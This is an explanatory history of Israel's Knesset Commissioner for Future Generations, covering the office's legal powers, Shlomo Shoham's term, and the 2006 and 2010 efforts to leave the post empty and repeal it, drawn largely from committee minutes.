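# Why Israel's Knesset Commission for Future Generations ended after 2006

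## What the Commissioner was and what the law allowed

Between 2002 and 2006 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had a Commissioner for Future Generations, whose job was to advise members on how bills might affect people not yet born. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, was the only person to hold the post. Nobody replaced him when his term ended in 2006, and some years later the Knesset repealed the chapter of law that had created the job.

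The people involved disagreed about why the commission ended. Yariv Levin and Moshe Gafni, who sponsored the repeal, told a Knesset committee in November 2010 that an appointed official should not steer elected ones, and that parliament's own research service already gave members the facts they needed. Shoham said at the same meeting that the campaign against the office came from people whose interests it had hurt. The Knesset's uncorrected Hebrew minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), record their exchange. In *נציבות הדורות הבאים*, a later position paper from Reichman University, Lior Ackerman and Hadar Garma blamed the cost of the office and, above all, governments that planned for the short term and would not accept its powers.

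### How a bill becomes law in the Knesset

The Knesset is a single chamber of 120 members, elected from party lists, and every Israeli government has been a coalition. Bills come either from the government or from individual members. A government bill goes through three votes of the full chamber, called readings. A member's bill must first pass an additional vote, the preliminary reading, and normally has to wait 45 days before that vote.

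The House Committee, which looks after parliament's own rules and arrangements, can waive the waiting period. Its legal adviser, Arbel Astrahan, said at a meeting in October 2006 that the committee has to be convinced that the bill is important or urgent, or that there are other special reasons (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2006).

Committees do most of the detailed work on a bill, between its readings. Each covers a subject, such as economics or constitutional law, and its chair decides when a bill comes up for debate. Committees also approve some secondary legislation, the regulations that ministers issue under existing laws. The Speaker presides over the parliament. The Research and Information Center provides members with facts but does not recommend positions. Governments introduce the Arrangements Law, a large bill of economic changes, alongside the budget and pass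 it quickly.

### Where the idea came from

Yosef "Tommy" Lapid, who led the secular party Shinui and later became justice minister, initiated the bill. Shoham's small office, the Knesset Commission for Future Generations, credited him in an English brochure about its work. Avraham Poraz, another Shinui politician, had a smaller part as one of the six sponsors listed in the brochure: Lapid, Victor Brailovsky, Eliezer Sandberg, Yehudit Naot, Poraz and Yosef Paritzky.

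In explanatory notes reprinted in the brochure, the sponsors argued that a law can have effects lawmakers never considered, and that the effects on the next generation or two are the hardest to work out. They thought politicians also had a motive not to try, because politicians look for answers to their voters' current problems and hope that the rest will "become the problem of another government or another Knesset". The sponsors wanted an ombudsman for the unborn who could examine any bill and appear before the relevant committee. Their examples were pollution, damage to pension funds, genetic engineering and the Millennium Bug, a date fault in older computer systems that they thought someone might have prevented by looking ahead in time.

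Lapid's first version of the bill would have set up a separate public corporation, and the finance minister appealed against it within the government. Justice ministry lawyers then helped Lapid redraft the bill so that the Commissioner would sit inside the Knesset and draw on its budget. This settled the immediate objection, but it also meant the office would depend for its money and appointments on the parliament whose bills it was supposed to question.

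The Constitution, Law and Justice Committee discussed the new draft at a fifteen-minute meeting on 31 July 2000 (*פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט*, 2000). Yael Dayan, a member of the Knesset, had said she would support the bill only if it included a fixed list of policy fields. Lapid agreed, saying that the office could otherwise stray into political matters. The chair, Amnon Rubinstein, had education, health and the economy added to the list and predicted that they would make up 90 percent of the work. Lapid also said that the Speaker was one of the bill's keenest supporters.

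The committee unanimously approved the bill for its first reading, though the attendance list includes only two committee members, Rubinstein and Lapid. It also includes Shoham, then the committee's legal adviser, who commented on the wording of the law he would later have to apply.

The bill had its first reading on 21 November 2000 and became law on 19 March 2001. Shoham took office on 1 January 2002.

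### The twelve fields and the five tasks

The Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14)* (2001), in English the Knesset Law (Amendment No. 14), added Chapter 8, sections 30 to 48, to the statute that governs parliament's internal workings.

Section 30 defines the Commissioner's remit as any matter with "considerable influence on future generations" in twelve fields: the environment, natural resources, science, development, education, health, the economy, demography, planning and building, quality of life, technology, and law. The Constitution, Law and Justice Committee could add other fields. The list omits defence and foreign affairs, which Shoham later pointed out when a member asked whether the office would have intervened in a debate about a referendum law.

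Under section 32 the Commissioner had five tasks:

- to give an opinion on bills of special concern to future generations;
- to do the same for secondary legislation that came before a committee;
- to send the Knesset reports with recommendations, whenever the Commissioner saw fit;
- to advise individual members;
- to report once a year on the office's own work.

The Commissioner was to follow "professional considerations only" in all of this. Members of the Knesset had to discuss the reports, in committee or in the full chamber, but did not have to act on them.

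### One bill, from notice to vote

The Knesset Secretariat had to send the Commissioner every bill tabled. If a member had tabled a bill in 2003 to let towns approve hotels closer to the shoreline, for example, the Commissioner would have received it without having to ask.

The Commissioner alone then decided whether future generations had a special interest in the bill. This discretion was wide because almost any law touches one of the twelve fields and has some effect later on. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 1 מישיבת ועדת המשנה של ועדת הכנסת* (2003) records that Shoham acknowledged this in June 2003 to a House Committee subcommittee that oversaw the office. He said that every budget or social decision concerned future generations, so he looked for matters where the connection was clear-cut and the office had some chance of making a difference.

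Inbal Gavrieli, a member of the subcommittee, thought "future generations" meant almost the same thing as the environment, because environmental damage is irreversible, while a bad decision on school funding can be corrected in the next budget. She also disliked the use of financial arguments on behalf of people not yet born. Shoham conceded this point but said he was relying on such arguments more and more because members accepted them more easily. For instance, he had argued during debate on the law for placing children with special needs in ordinary schools that each child who dropped out into special education would cost 150,000 shekels a year.

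The hotel bill would presumably have met any of these tests. After choosing it, the Commissioner notified the Speaker, who told the chair of the committee that would handle the bill. If the bill passed its preliminary reading, the chair had to invite the Commissioner to the committee's debate and agree on a date that left "reasonable time" to collect data and write an opinion.

The committee chair decided how much time was reasonable. The Hebrew text of section 34(e) is clear on this, but the unofficial English translation says "at his discretion", and "his" could be read as the Commissioner's. The section sets no minimum number of days, and Chapter 8 contains no penalty for a chair who went ahead too soon.

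At the hearing, the Commissioner presented the opinion and members discussed it. The Commissioner could attend any committee debate, and needed the chair's permission only when the debate was secret by law. According to a note on the flow chart in the Commission's brochure, a committee and the Commissioner could also agree on changes to a bill before its second and third readings, in which case no written opinion was necessary.

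The full chamber received a summary of any opinion the Commissioner gave on a bill. If the opinion was finished before the first reading, the summary appeared in the bill's explanatory notes. If it came later, the summary appeared in an appendix to the text that the committee sent back for the second and third readings. So every member voting on the hotel bill would have had the Commissioner's view in their papers. The Commissioner had no vote in committee or in the chamber, and members could pass the bill unchanged.

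### The right to information

The Commissioner's strongest power was to demand information from bodies outside the chamber. Section 35 covered "any information, document or report" needed for the job, and it applied to most bodies that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, inspects. These include ministries, local authorities and state enterprises. A body that received a demand had to hand the material over.

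A minister could block disclosure that might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but still had to release any harmless part. Material that another law kept secret was also exempt. Shoham told the House Committee in 2010 that the power had been very significant in environmental matters and had a lot of influence. Ministries and local authorities hold much of the information that a critic of a planning or pollution bill would need. Section 35 has no penalty for refusal either.

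### Advice, or an informal veto?

The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) describes the office much as the statute does: it could examine bills and regulations and express opinions on them, in committee or as an attachment. Nothing in Chapter 8 let the Commissioner stop or amend a bill or postpone a vote.

According to NCSDs' short directory entry, *National Commission for Future Generations*, the World Future Council, an organisation that promotes offices of this kind, holds that the Commission had "an informal veto power over law-making". This is a claim about politics in practice, and the law gives it no direct support. If the Commission had such a veto, it most likely came from the clause on reasonable time. A committee in a hurry might drop a provision rather than wait for an opinion on it, although the wording of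 section 34(e) always allowed the chair to refuse to wait.

The Commission had itself encouraged a broader reading of its powers. In its brochure, it described an office with "the means to prevent such legislation from taking place", meaning harmful laws, and with the authority to initiate bills. Chapter 8 grants neither power. The Commissioner could recommend laws, and by June 2003 many of Shoham's proposals had become bills before the Knesset, but they needed members' votes like any other bill.

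By 2010 Shoham described the office much more modestly. He told the Knesset House Committee that it did not bind anyone or delay bills. He acknowledged that people had complained of delays, and said he would not mind losing the clause. Dov Khenin, a member who opposed the repeal, said the Knesset could decide against the Commissioner and had done so. Khenin had not been in parliament while the office was running, so his account was secondhand, but the point fits the statute.

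### Five years of work in figures

At that 2010 meeting Shoham also said that in five years the office had intervened in 273 matters, 93 of them bills. It had submitted 145 position papers and opinions and made 73 recommendations on legislation. The office thus intervened in about 55 matters a year, roughly two thirds of which were not bills.

The figures are evidence that the office was busy, but poor evidence of its influence. Shoham produced them while arguing against abolition, and he skipped his examples for lack of time, so the members heard only totals. He did not say how many of the 93 bills changed, or how many would have changed anyway because a ministry or a green group was pressing for the same thing. The categories may also overlap, since a single paper could count as an opinion and contain a recommendation.

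A count of interventions also gives every matter the same weight, including two that Shoham described to the Knesset subcommittee in 2003. He considered the first a major success. The state was separating the railway from the authority that ran it together with the ports, and after a hard debate in the Economics Committee the railway kept assets worth more than 5 billion shekels, which it could use to finance new lines. The second was a proposed law to protect the Mediterranean coast. Shoham wanted a clause declaring the beaches public property, but the state feared having to compensate people who already held rights there, and he had not secured the clause by the time of the meeting.

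In 2003, Shoham said that a fair number of bills had changed because of the office, that many measures had been dropped from the government's economic plan, and that other cases had ended in compromises he was not entirely happy with. This is more useful than the totals for judging the office's results, but it is his own assessment, and he gave it at a meeting where he was also asking for more staff.

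The count may miss some of the office's influence. Shoham told the House Committee that the main work was usually to propose changes to a bill he otherwise accepted, and that much of this happened behind the scenes. When a committee chair agreed to such a change in advance, the Commissioner did not need to write an opinion, so the change would not appear in the 145 papers.

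## How the post was left empty in 2006 and then repealed

Only the Speaker could start the search for a Commissioner. Under the Knesset's 2001 amendment, the Speaker had to set up a six-person search committee. Three members were the chairs of the House Committee, the State Control Committee and the committee on science and technology. The House Committee picked the other three, who had to be academics with expertise in different fields from the list of twelve. The search committee sent the Speaker at least two names, each backed by at least four of its members. The Speaker then chose one, subject to the House Committee's approval.

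Candidates needed a degree in one of the twelve fields and five years' professional experience in one, and they had to have stayed out of party politics for two years. They did not have to be judges, so the next Commissioner could have been an economist or an ecologist without any change in the law. Such an appointment could have addressed a concern of Avigdor Yitzhaki, who brought the first bill to abolish the post and told members in 2006 that he was not sure a retired judge should represent future generations.

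Two further sections should have prevented a gap between Commissioners. Section 41 let the Speaker give a serving Commissioner another term. Section 48 required the Speaker to name a member of the Commissioner's staff who would take over all the duties and powers if the post fell vacant, until a successor started work.

### When the deadline fell

Under Section 40, the Speaker was to appoint the next Commissioner "as far as possible" between 90 and 30 days before the sitting Commissioner's term ended. A term lasted five years from the day of appointment, so Shoham's later start, on 1 January 2002, did not extend his term.

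At the House Committee meeting of 30 October 2006, members disagreed about the deadline for a new appointment. According to the Knesset's minutes, Shelly Yachimovich of the Labour Party said the law required one by 28 October. Dalia Itzik, the Speaker, said this was wrong and that the formal date was 28 November. Reuven Rivlin, who had been Speaker until that spring, mentioned 29 November. Ruhama Avraham, who chaired the committee, said Shoham had been appointed in November 2001 and his term would end in early November.

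Most of this confusion disappears if Yachimovich was giving the last day for choosing a successor, while Itzik and Rivlin were giving the end of Shoham's term. Thirty days before 28 November is 29 October, one day off Yachimovich's date. The period for choosing a successor therefore opened at the end of August and very probably closed a day or two before the committee met. If Rivlin's date is right, the deadline was the day of the meeting. Avraham's date would put the deadline in early October, although she told Yachimovich that it had not yet passed.

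Itzik maintained that the law would oblige her to appoint someone in another 45 days. None of the dates supports this. The words "as far as possible" allowed her some delay but hardly excused her from starting. A search committee that had to invite candidates, examine them and agree on two would have needed much of the summer. The Knesset had probably missed the deadline for the first appointment too. The 2001 amendment allowed six months from the day it took effect, and a November appointment came about eight months after the law passed.

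### An election, a war and no search

After the election of 28 March 2006, the centrist party Kadima formed a coalition under Ehud Olmert, and Itzik, a Kadima member and former environment minister, replaced Rivlin of Likud as Speaker. By her account, members from both right and left repeatedly told her that the Commissioner was unnecessary. She consulted widely, decided that they were right, and did not set up a search committee.

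Itzik also mentioned the war that Israel fought in Lebanon that July and August, and said she had not thought members' minds were free to deal with the matter. The war may explain some weeks of the delay but not the decision, because Avraham attributed the delay to the Speaker's wish for a reorganisation and told the committee that without the Speaker there was nothing for Avraham to convene. Itzik did not dispute this. She said she was carrying out an efficiency measure and that the office's existence had no justification at all.

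In practice, Shoham had already left. He told the committee that he was on retirement leave and had come only because he felt he owed it to the public. Itzik said she had told him her plans and that he had asked her to say he wanted to leave. When Nissim Zeev of Shas, an ultra-Orthodox party, asked whether Shoham would carry on until the end of November, Itzik said she did not know.

### The request to skip the waiting period

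Yitzhaki, the coalition's chair in the Knesset and a former director-general of the prime minister's office, wanted the House Committee to waive the 45-day waiting period for his bill. He argued that this was a rare opportunity because Shoham's term was ending and the Knesset would not be dismissing anyone. Once it appointed a successor, he said, it would be stuck with that person and the existing arrangement for five years. He said he supported the principle of looking after future generations and wanted to pass a better law very soon.

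He was right about the timing, because with the normal wait the full chamber could not have voted until about mid-December, after Shoham's term had ended. But the rush existed only because Itzik had not started a search, as Yachimovich pointed out. She told the committee that the people responsible should have been interviewing candidates months earlier and that the Knesset was breaking its own law. At first she blamed Avraham, who would have chaired the search. When Avraham replied that only the Speaker could set it up, Yachimovich accepted this and blamed Itzik instead. Yachimovich also said that members could have discussed reform during the whole parliamentary session that had just passed, and that she had looked hard in Yitzhaki's bill for any sign of good intentions towards the office. Yitzhaki answered that his intentions were clear to anyone who knew him.

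Rivlin said nothing would happen if the Knesset decided after 29 November, because the Speaker and the House Committee could appoint someone temporarily while members revised the law. He said the law had gone through four votes and more than a year and a half of discussion, and that its repeal deserved the same care. Section 48 already provided for a stand-in, so his suggestion needed no new legislation. It also addressed Yitzhaki's main worry, because a stand-in would not have had a five-year term. Avraham replied that she did not think it right to appoint someone and then remove them.

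The committee had treated another bill differently that morning. Esterina Tartman of Yisrael Beiteinu, a right-wing party, had asked it to waive the waiting period for a bill that would let 80 members expel a colleague. Itzik persuaded her to withdraw the request so that members could study the proposal first. The cases differed in that Itzik thought Tartman's bill was unconstitutional. But in the debate on that bill, Dov Khenin of the left-wing party Hadash made an argument that applied to both. He said the committee should never waive the wait for bills about the Knesset's own rules and working methods, because those bills most needed public discussion and never became urgent overnight.

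Shoham and his staff did not hear most of the debate. Yaakov Margi of Shas had asked them to leave so that members could speak freely, and Avraham agreed once Shoham had made his statement. Zehava Galon of Meretz, a small left-wing opposition party, protested that corporate lobbyists were allowed to stay during such discussions. She said she was open to finding another way to do the office's work, but that Itzik should first come to the committee and explain the alternative.

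The committee approved the waiver by 15 votes to 4, with no abstentions.

### The vote in the full chamber

The Knesset debated the bill two days later, on 1 November 2006. According to its record of the sitting, Yitzhaki went further than he had in committee. He promised, as coalition chair, that members would see a proposal for a replacement with a new structure and reasonable costs before the first reading. Yachimovich asked how he could improve something by abolishing it. Rivlin made the same point, reading out the bill's single clause, which declared the law void, and asking what would be left to amend. He had his own ideas for reform, and thought the head of the Knesset's legal service might lead the commission, provided it stayed separate from the legal advisers, because their job was to help members and the Commissioner's was to stand up to them.

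Two members from parties to the right of Kadima then supported repeal. Zvi Hendel, of the joint list of the National Union and the National Religious Party, said that every law was supposed to serve future generations and that a member who did not know this should not be there. He added that the Knesset had created the post in 2001 partly for reasons unrelated to its merits, but did not say what they were. Moshe Kahlon of Likud said he seldom disagreed with Rivlin but would vote for the bill.

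Both men also removed their names from a request for a roll-call vote, in which each member votes aloud. The request needed 20 signatures, and the withdrawals left it short. Yachimovich offered her name, but that replaced only one of the two, and Itzik moved straight to the vote. Galon shouted that the coalition had rushed the vote through without giving the bill's opponents time to find more signatures. Itzik told another critic that the result was too clear for a roll call to have mattered.

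The bill passed its preliminary reading by 56 votes to 15, and the other 49 of the Knesset's 120 members did not vote for or against it. Itzik was surely right about the outcome, but the record has only totals and no roll call, so it does not show which parties the 15 opponents belonged to.

The bill went to the House Committee, which was supposed to prepare it for its first reading. Neither the bill nor the replacement that Yitzhaki had promised became law. Four years later Chapter 8 was still in force and the post was empty, so the Speaker's duties to appoint a Commissioner and to name a stand-in had continued throughout. Rivlin, the most prominent defender of the law in 2006, became Speaker again in 2009 and also left the post empty.

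### The repeal bill of 2010

The second bill came from Yariv Levin of Likud and Moshe Gafni of United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party. It had a single clause, voiding Chapter 8 of the Knesset Law. Levin chaired the House Committee, so he presided over its debate on his own bill on 23 November 2010. The bill had already passed its preliminary reading, and Gafni said that few members had voted against it. Levin had met Shoham twice before the debate, once in the Speaker's office, and reported that they had so far agreed on nothing.

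According to the Knesset's minutes of that meeting, Gafni said the Knesset had been breaking its own law for years, because the law called for a Commissioner and there was none. He argued that the Knesset should carry out the laws it passed and that, because this was a bad law, it had to repeal it.

Yachimovich had also started from the fact that the Knesset was breaking its own law, but in 2006 she concluded that it should comply. Since the Knesset could end the breach by either complying with the law or changing it, the breach alone was not a reason to prefer repeal. Gafni's separate reason was that members already had too many officials and judges overseeing them, and he had voted against the law in 2001. Levin also objected to the office on principle. The empty post still made repeal much easier, because abolition in 2006 would have meant closing a working office with staff, while by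 2010, as Avraham Michaeli of Shas put it, the bill would only cancel something that did not exist in practice.

The National Union of Israeli Students and Life and Environment, an umbrella body for green groups, proposed a compromise that would have kept a Commissioner but narrowed the role to exclude foreign affairs and defence. Each new Knesset could have replaced the Commissioner, which would have met Yitzhaki's old complaint about being tied to one person for five years. Levin praised the work behind the proposal but said he considered it much worse than the existing law, partly because it added a public council to guide the Commissioner.

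Khenin and Shoham asked for a study day on how other parliaments handled long-term questions. Levin refused, but promised another committee debate before the second and third readings. He also agreed to say in the bill's explanatory notes that the committee would consider whether the Research and Information Center could take over some of the work.

The committee then approved the bill by 4 votes to 1. Khenin and Nitzan Horowitz of Meretz had both spoken against it, so at least one of them did not vote. The bill still had to go through three readings in the full chamber. The Knesset later repealed Chapter 8, so Gaby Lasky, Mossi Raz and colleagues (2021) had to propose a new commission when they tried to revive the idea in *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים*.

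### Who was left to defend the office

The people who had created the post were no longer in the Knesset to protect it. All six sponsors of the original bill came from Shinui, which won 15 seats in 2003, split early in 2006 and won none in that year's election. Avraham Burg, the Speaker when the law passed, had left parliament in 2004. When Yitzhaki's bill came up, no member had the personal stake in the post that Tommy Lapid would have had.

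Itzik nevertheless cited one of the founders, Avraham Poraz, in her case against the Commission. She told the House Committee that she had invited him to her office and that he had said of the Commissioner, "it was a failure". According to her, he thought the intentions had been good but the idea had not worked out. Two days later, in the full chamber, she declined to quote him exactly but said he had done much more than encourage her.

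This is weak evidence, because Poraz was absent both times and Itzik was arguing for the bill when she reported his words. She also gave him a larger role as the week went on, describing him on Monday as one of the initiators of the idea and by Wednesday as the man who had produced the law. The original bill had been Lapid's, and Itzik did not tell members what Lapid thought. Still, Poraz probably did say something of the kind, since Itzik said he had given her permission to quote him, and it would have been risky to invent the opinion of a well-known politician who could have contradicted her the next day.

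The office's remaining defenders came from several parties but did not win their parties' support. In 2006 they included Galon from Meretz, Rivlin from Likud and Yachimovich from Labour, which was in the coalition. Kahlon's speech showed that Rivlin could not count on his Likud colleagues. In 2010 only Khenin and Horowitz, from two small left-wing parties, defended the office in committee.

Most of the office's defenders also had doubts about it. Yachimovich thought the Knesset should re-examine how the office worked, although she saw its real problem as members being able to ignore it. Rivlin said he had many criticisms. Khenin acknowledged problems before his time, and Horowitz was willing to cut the staff and found the title of the post a little pompous. Shoham himself offered to give up some of the powers. These concessions were reasonable if the aim was a compromise, but they left hardly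 anyone in parliament defending the office as it stood.

Kadima's record makes it harder to blame the repeal simply on governments that disliked criticism, as Ackerman and Garma do. The party led the coalition in 2006, when Yitzhaki brought his bill. By 2010 it was the largest opposition party, so it had no government to protect and might have found an office that could question government bills useful. Rachel Adatto still told the House Committee that Kadima supported repeal, though the party may partly have been standing by its earlier position. Yitzhaki had promised a better commission, but Adatto thought the country no longer needed one because the environment ministry had grown stronger, green organisations were more involved in committee work, and many members now took up these issues themselves.

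Shoham said the attempt to get rid of the office began when the government, the prime minister and the Speaker all changed. The dates are consistent with this. Hungary, which Shoham told the committee in 2010 had set up its own office after Israel's example, offers a partial comparison. The Hungarian parliament elected its first Commissioner for Future Generations in 2008. Two years later the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority, and from 2012 the Commissioner became a deputy within a general ombudsman's office. In both countries the office closed or lost its independence within a few years of a change of majority. But the Hungarian government was reorganising its other ombudsmen at the same time, so the change was not aimed only at future generations. It also had to pass legislation to reduce the post, while in Israel the Speaker could halt the Commissioner's work by not starting a search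 for a successor.

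## Whether the office cost too much and duplicated other staff

Dalia Itzik told the House Committee in October 2006 that the Commission's cost was "plainly intolerable", but she gave no figure. Avigdor Yitzhaki had already told the committee that the Knesset's budget for the following year included 5 million shekels for the office. Shoham, who spoke after Yitzhaki, put the cost at 2.3 million shekels for six posts, including his own.

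Nissim Zeev asked Shoham to explain the difference. Ruhama Avraham replied that Zeev could ask the Knesset officials in the room, and Shoham said only that it was a very small unit. The Knesset's minutes contain no answer from the officials, although the director-general, Avi Balashnikov, was there and Yitzhaki had said he could give the cost. Itzik could also have settled the matter, since the Speaker is in charge of the Knesset's budget and staff, according to the State Comptroller's annual report 57B (2007). She told members that a Speaker sees sums of money that they do not, and asked Shelly Yachimovich to trust her.

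Shoham's figure works out at about 383,000 shekels a year for each of the six posts, or 32,000 a month. Yitzhaki's works out at about 833,000 a year, which salaries alone can hardly explain. His 5 million probably included other costs, such as the offices and outside consultants that Itzik complained about. The Hebrew word he used, which means something like "the whole set-up", fits this reading. If his figure did include those costs, both men may have been right, and his was closer to what the Knesset would save by closing the office.

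Nobody at the meeting compared either sum with the Knesset's total budget. Itzik said that, to save money, she had refused to pay bills of 20,000 or 30,000 shekels that members had brought her for outside advice. Divided among the 120 members, the Commission's annual cost was about 19,000 shekels each by Shoham's figure and 42,000 by Yitzhaki's, or roughly one such bill per member.

The Knesset does not seem to have badly needed the money. Its joint budget committee met in March 2007 to discuss how to use funds left over from 2006, though it may already have promised some of them to other projects (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 9*, 2007).

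### A cheaper office or none

Itzik thought the Commission had too many people and offices it did not need, and she said it kept submitting receipts from consultants. She spent longest on pay, arguing that a prime minister has to make hard decisions every day and Knesset members have heavy duties, but that she saw no reason for salaries like those at the Commission. She did not say how high they were. Even Reuven Rivlin had reservations about the Commissioner's pay. His remark is garbled in the minutes, but he seems to have meant that Shoham kept his previous salary when he took the post.

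Shoham answered that the Knesset could choose a successor who was not a judge and pay them less, which is a good reply to a complaint about salaries. The Knesset could also have moved the office to smaller rooms and stopped paying consultants, without repealing Chapter 8.

It had controlled the number of staff from the start. In June 2003 Shoham told the subcommittee that oversaw the office that his first staffing plan had been badly received. Members of the House Committee had said that the country had no money and that he only wanted to look after his own bureau and get an official car. He added that he did not have one. At that point three half-time employees covered the twelve fields. One handled the environment, one education and health, and one coordinated everything. Nobody was formally responsible for several fields, including the economy, demography and technology.

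Shoham asked to extend the hours of these three and to hire another secretary and a legal intern, and said his existing budget would cover it all. By February 2004 he had approval for four more half-time posts but not for the intern, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 2* (2004). He also relied on volunteers from the Technion, Tel Aviv University and other research bodies, and said in 2003 that without them the office would not have managed a hundredth of what it did.

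Itzik also argued against a cheaper office. She said that even if the Knesset hired someone for a quarter of the salary and stopped paying consultants, she had a feeling that Dov Khenin and other members would produce much better work with the same money. Rivlin pointed out that the Knesset paid for outside advice only for committees. Itzik's argument that the office was poor value at any price depends on whether it was doing anything useful.

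She also weakened the case for savings by promising that the staff would move elsewhere rather than lose their jobs. If she meant elsewhere in the Knesset, the Knesset would have kept paying most of the six salaries. She had also just approved two more legal advisers for the Knesset, and she wanted their department to take over part of the Commission's work.

By 2010 the post was empty, so cost was an argument against reviving the office rather than for ending it. At that year's House Committee meeting, Avraham Michaeli said it made no sense, for the budget or otherwise, to keep two bodies doing similar work. Nobody at the meeting gave a figure for the cost.

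### Whether members used it

Yitzhaki said he had made little use of the Commission's work, either as a member or earlier, when he ran the prime minister's office. David Azoulai of Shas said that in ten years in the Knesset he had hardly used it, even though he had chaired the Interior Committee. When Zehava Galon asked Azoulai whether he had used the Research and Information Center, he said he had used it "a lot."

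Itzik made the most sweeping complaint. She said that in 14 years as a member she had never received a paper from the Commission, and that she did not remember her former party, Labour, receiving one either. The Commission had existed for less than five of those years. Even so, her claim is hard to take literally, because Shoham told the subcommittee in 2003 that he had sent members his first annual report before formally tabling it. Summaries of the Commission's opinions on bills were also supposed to reach every member. Perhaps Itzik meant that she had never received anything she found useful.

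Azoulai's account is easier to believe. He could use both of the services he was comparing, and he said he took the subject seriously and wanted the Knesset to find a substitute among its existing staff. The subcommittee's attendance lists also suggest that few members were interested. Two came in June 2003, when the chair, Omri Sharon, opened by congratulating everyone who had fought for a place on it, presumably as a joke. Sharon was the only member at the February 2004 meeting, and the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 3* (2004) shows that he was again the only one in August.

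Some members did use the office. On the day Shoham was appointed, Naomi Chazan called out during a debate on national infrastructure planning to ask where the Commissioner was. Shoham decided to study the subject first. He told the subcommittee that other members had asked him to intervene. By February 2004 the Commission had worked with Likud members to remove the law on placing children with special needs in ordinary schools from the Arrangements Law. It had also given a subcommittee on environmental hazards a report on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, and helped prepare a bill on recycling tyres.

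At the same meeting Shoham went through the measures in the government's economic plans that the office had taken up, including changes to child benefits, public housing and the long school day. He said about 80 percent had been resolved and claimed only part of the credit. He also said the finance ministry sometimes put in measures so that it could remove them later. Some of these successes would therefore have happened without him.

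His favourite example was the railway. In 2006 he reminded Yitzhaki of the battle over it and said 45 billion shekels had been at stake, but in 2003 he had mentioned 5 billion. One of the figures may be an error in the uncorrected minutes. Either way, the dispute was about which public body would hold the assets, so he could not count the sum as a saving that offset the cost of his office.

In 2004 the Commission did much of its work where most members would not have seen it. Shoham described contacts with ministries, universities, the United Nations and other parliaments. In August he had just held a meeting on obesity with the health and education ministries, the army and the health funds, and he was helping to draft legislation for Shlomo Dovrat's committee on school reform. So a member could honestly say the Commission had done nothing for them even though its staff were very busy.

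Rivlin thought members were using the wrong test. He told the House Committee that the law was meant to stand up to members, not to help them. Advising individual members was only one of the Commissioner's five tasks, and a member who had never asked for advice might still have voted on a bill that the office had changed. Galon said that some people in the coalition had very much disliked what the Commission did about the Arrangements Law and budget transfers, which suggests that its work had some effect.

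This counts more against the claim that the office was useless than against the claim that it was poor value. Most of the evidence that the office changed anything comes from Shoham, while people who wanted to close it supplied most of the evidence that it didn't.

### Which tasks other staff could take over

Under section 31 of the Knesset's 2001 amendment, the Commissioner was to give members "data and opinions". Other staff could supply most of the data but could not as easily replace the opinions.

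Itzik wanted the legal advisers and the Research and Information Center to examine how laws would affect future generations, with the question "built in" to all legislation. The legal department already reviewed every bill, so it could have looked for long-term effects at the same time. But Shoham said a legal adviser could not take a position on whether a bill was good policy.

In 2003 Shoham mentioned that the lawyers had been afraid the Commission would overlap with their work by going into legal matters. Sharon told him that this was over and that it was a pity to bring it up. Shoham said that he did not comment on whether bills were lawful.

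The case for the Center was much stronger by 2010. Moshe Gafni told the House Committee that the Center had begun to work on a large scale since the law passed, and that members relied on it completely. Shoham largely agreed. According to the Knesset's minutes, he said much of his old staff was no longer necessary because the Center was so well developed, and that a future Commissioner could ask its researchers for help.

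He said that the Commissioner had the power to demand information and the Center did not. But Yariv Levin thought the law now gave the Center such a power, and the committee's legal adviser, Arbel Astrahan, confirmed it. So the Commissioner's strongest power, at least in its basic form, no longer distinguished the post from the Center.

Nitzan Horowitz named two differences that remained. The Center's researchers worked only on request, and they described the present situation without examining a bill's later effects. Working only on request matters because a long-term problem is easy to miss if no member thinks to ask about it.

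Levin did not accept the second difference. He said the Center could already provide forecasts, such as how large the Bedouin population in a given area would be in 2020 if current trends continued. For a proposed railway to Eilat, he wanted to know the range of cost estimates, how much freight it might carry and whether people would move there. Members could then weigh this information themselves. Shoham replied that extending current trends was only a small part of thinking about the future, but he did not explain the rest.

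Naor Yerushalmi, who ran Life and Environment, gave a more concrete example of what facts alone might leave out. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to argue against the prevailing view. Its staff gave their own opinion of the available information. This is a kind of duplication, but the department is there because other analysts may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the same facts.

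The Center could not do this under its existing rules. Gafni thought members could simply tell the Center to give its opinion as well. Rachel Adatto remarked that this would turn the Center into a Commissioner. Levin did not want that either. He and Khenin agreed that the Center's job was to give information, not opinions, and Levin called this the heart of the issue.

Horowitz asked whether the Center could at least start studies on its own initiative. Levin said he was very much in favour and that the Knesset should allow it whatever happened to the bill. He added that this needed no legislation, because the law did not set out the Center's work apart from its right to information. The committee could therefore have recommended the change that day, but it put the matter off.

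## Whether the office had too much power over legislators and ministries

The most practical complaint was that the Commissioner's office slowed bills down. A committee chair had to allow the Commissioner reasonable time to give an opinion, and the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development considers this perhaps the Commission's most significant power. It quotes Shoham as saying that a Commissioner could cause "uncomfortable delays" on critical issues but risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He said the office therefore rarely used the power, and when it did, it acted by implication and behind the scenes.

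The complaint that the office delayed bills is hard to check, because an informal request for more time may leave no record. Nobody at the House Committee's meetings in 2006 or 2010 named a bill that the office had delayed, or said for how long.

Delay mattered most for the Arrangements Law, which the government wants to pass together with the budget. A two-week delay would hardly affect an ordinary member's bill, but it could push a measure out of that package. Shelly Yachimovich thought the hurry was a reason to keep the office. She said in 2006 that the Knesset passed laws through the Arrangements Law so hastily, and with so little foresight, that it badly needed someone to look ahead.

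By 2010, Shoham was willing to give up the clause. According to the Knesset's minutes, he suggested members could also drop the duty to invite the Commissioner to debates on bills. The office would then have kept its rights to receive information and publish opinions, but a chair could have ignored it completely. If delay had been the main problem, the committee could have solved it by deleting a few lines of Chapter 8.

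### Conflicts with the coalition and the ministries

Shoham told the House Committee in 2006 that his positions had more than once clashed with a coalition chair's, especially on the state budget. He had asked for a multi-year budget and for the government to consider the future when it brought in the Arrangements Law. Such a budget would presumably have left coalition parties with less to bargain over each year.

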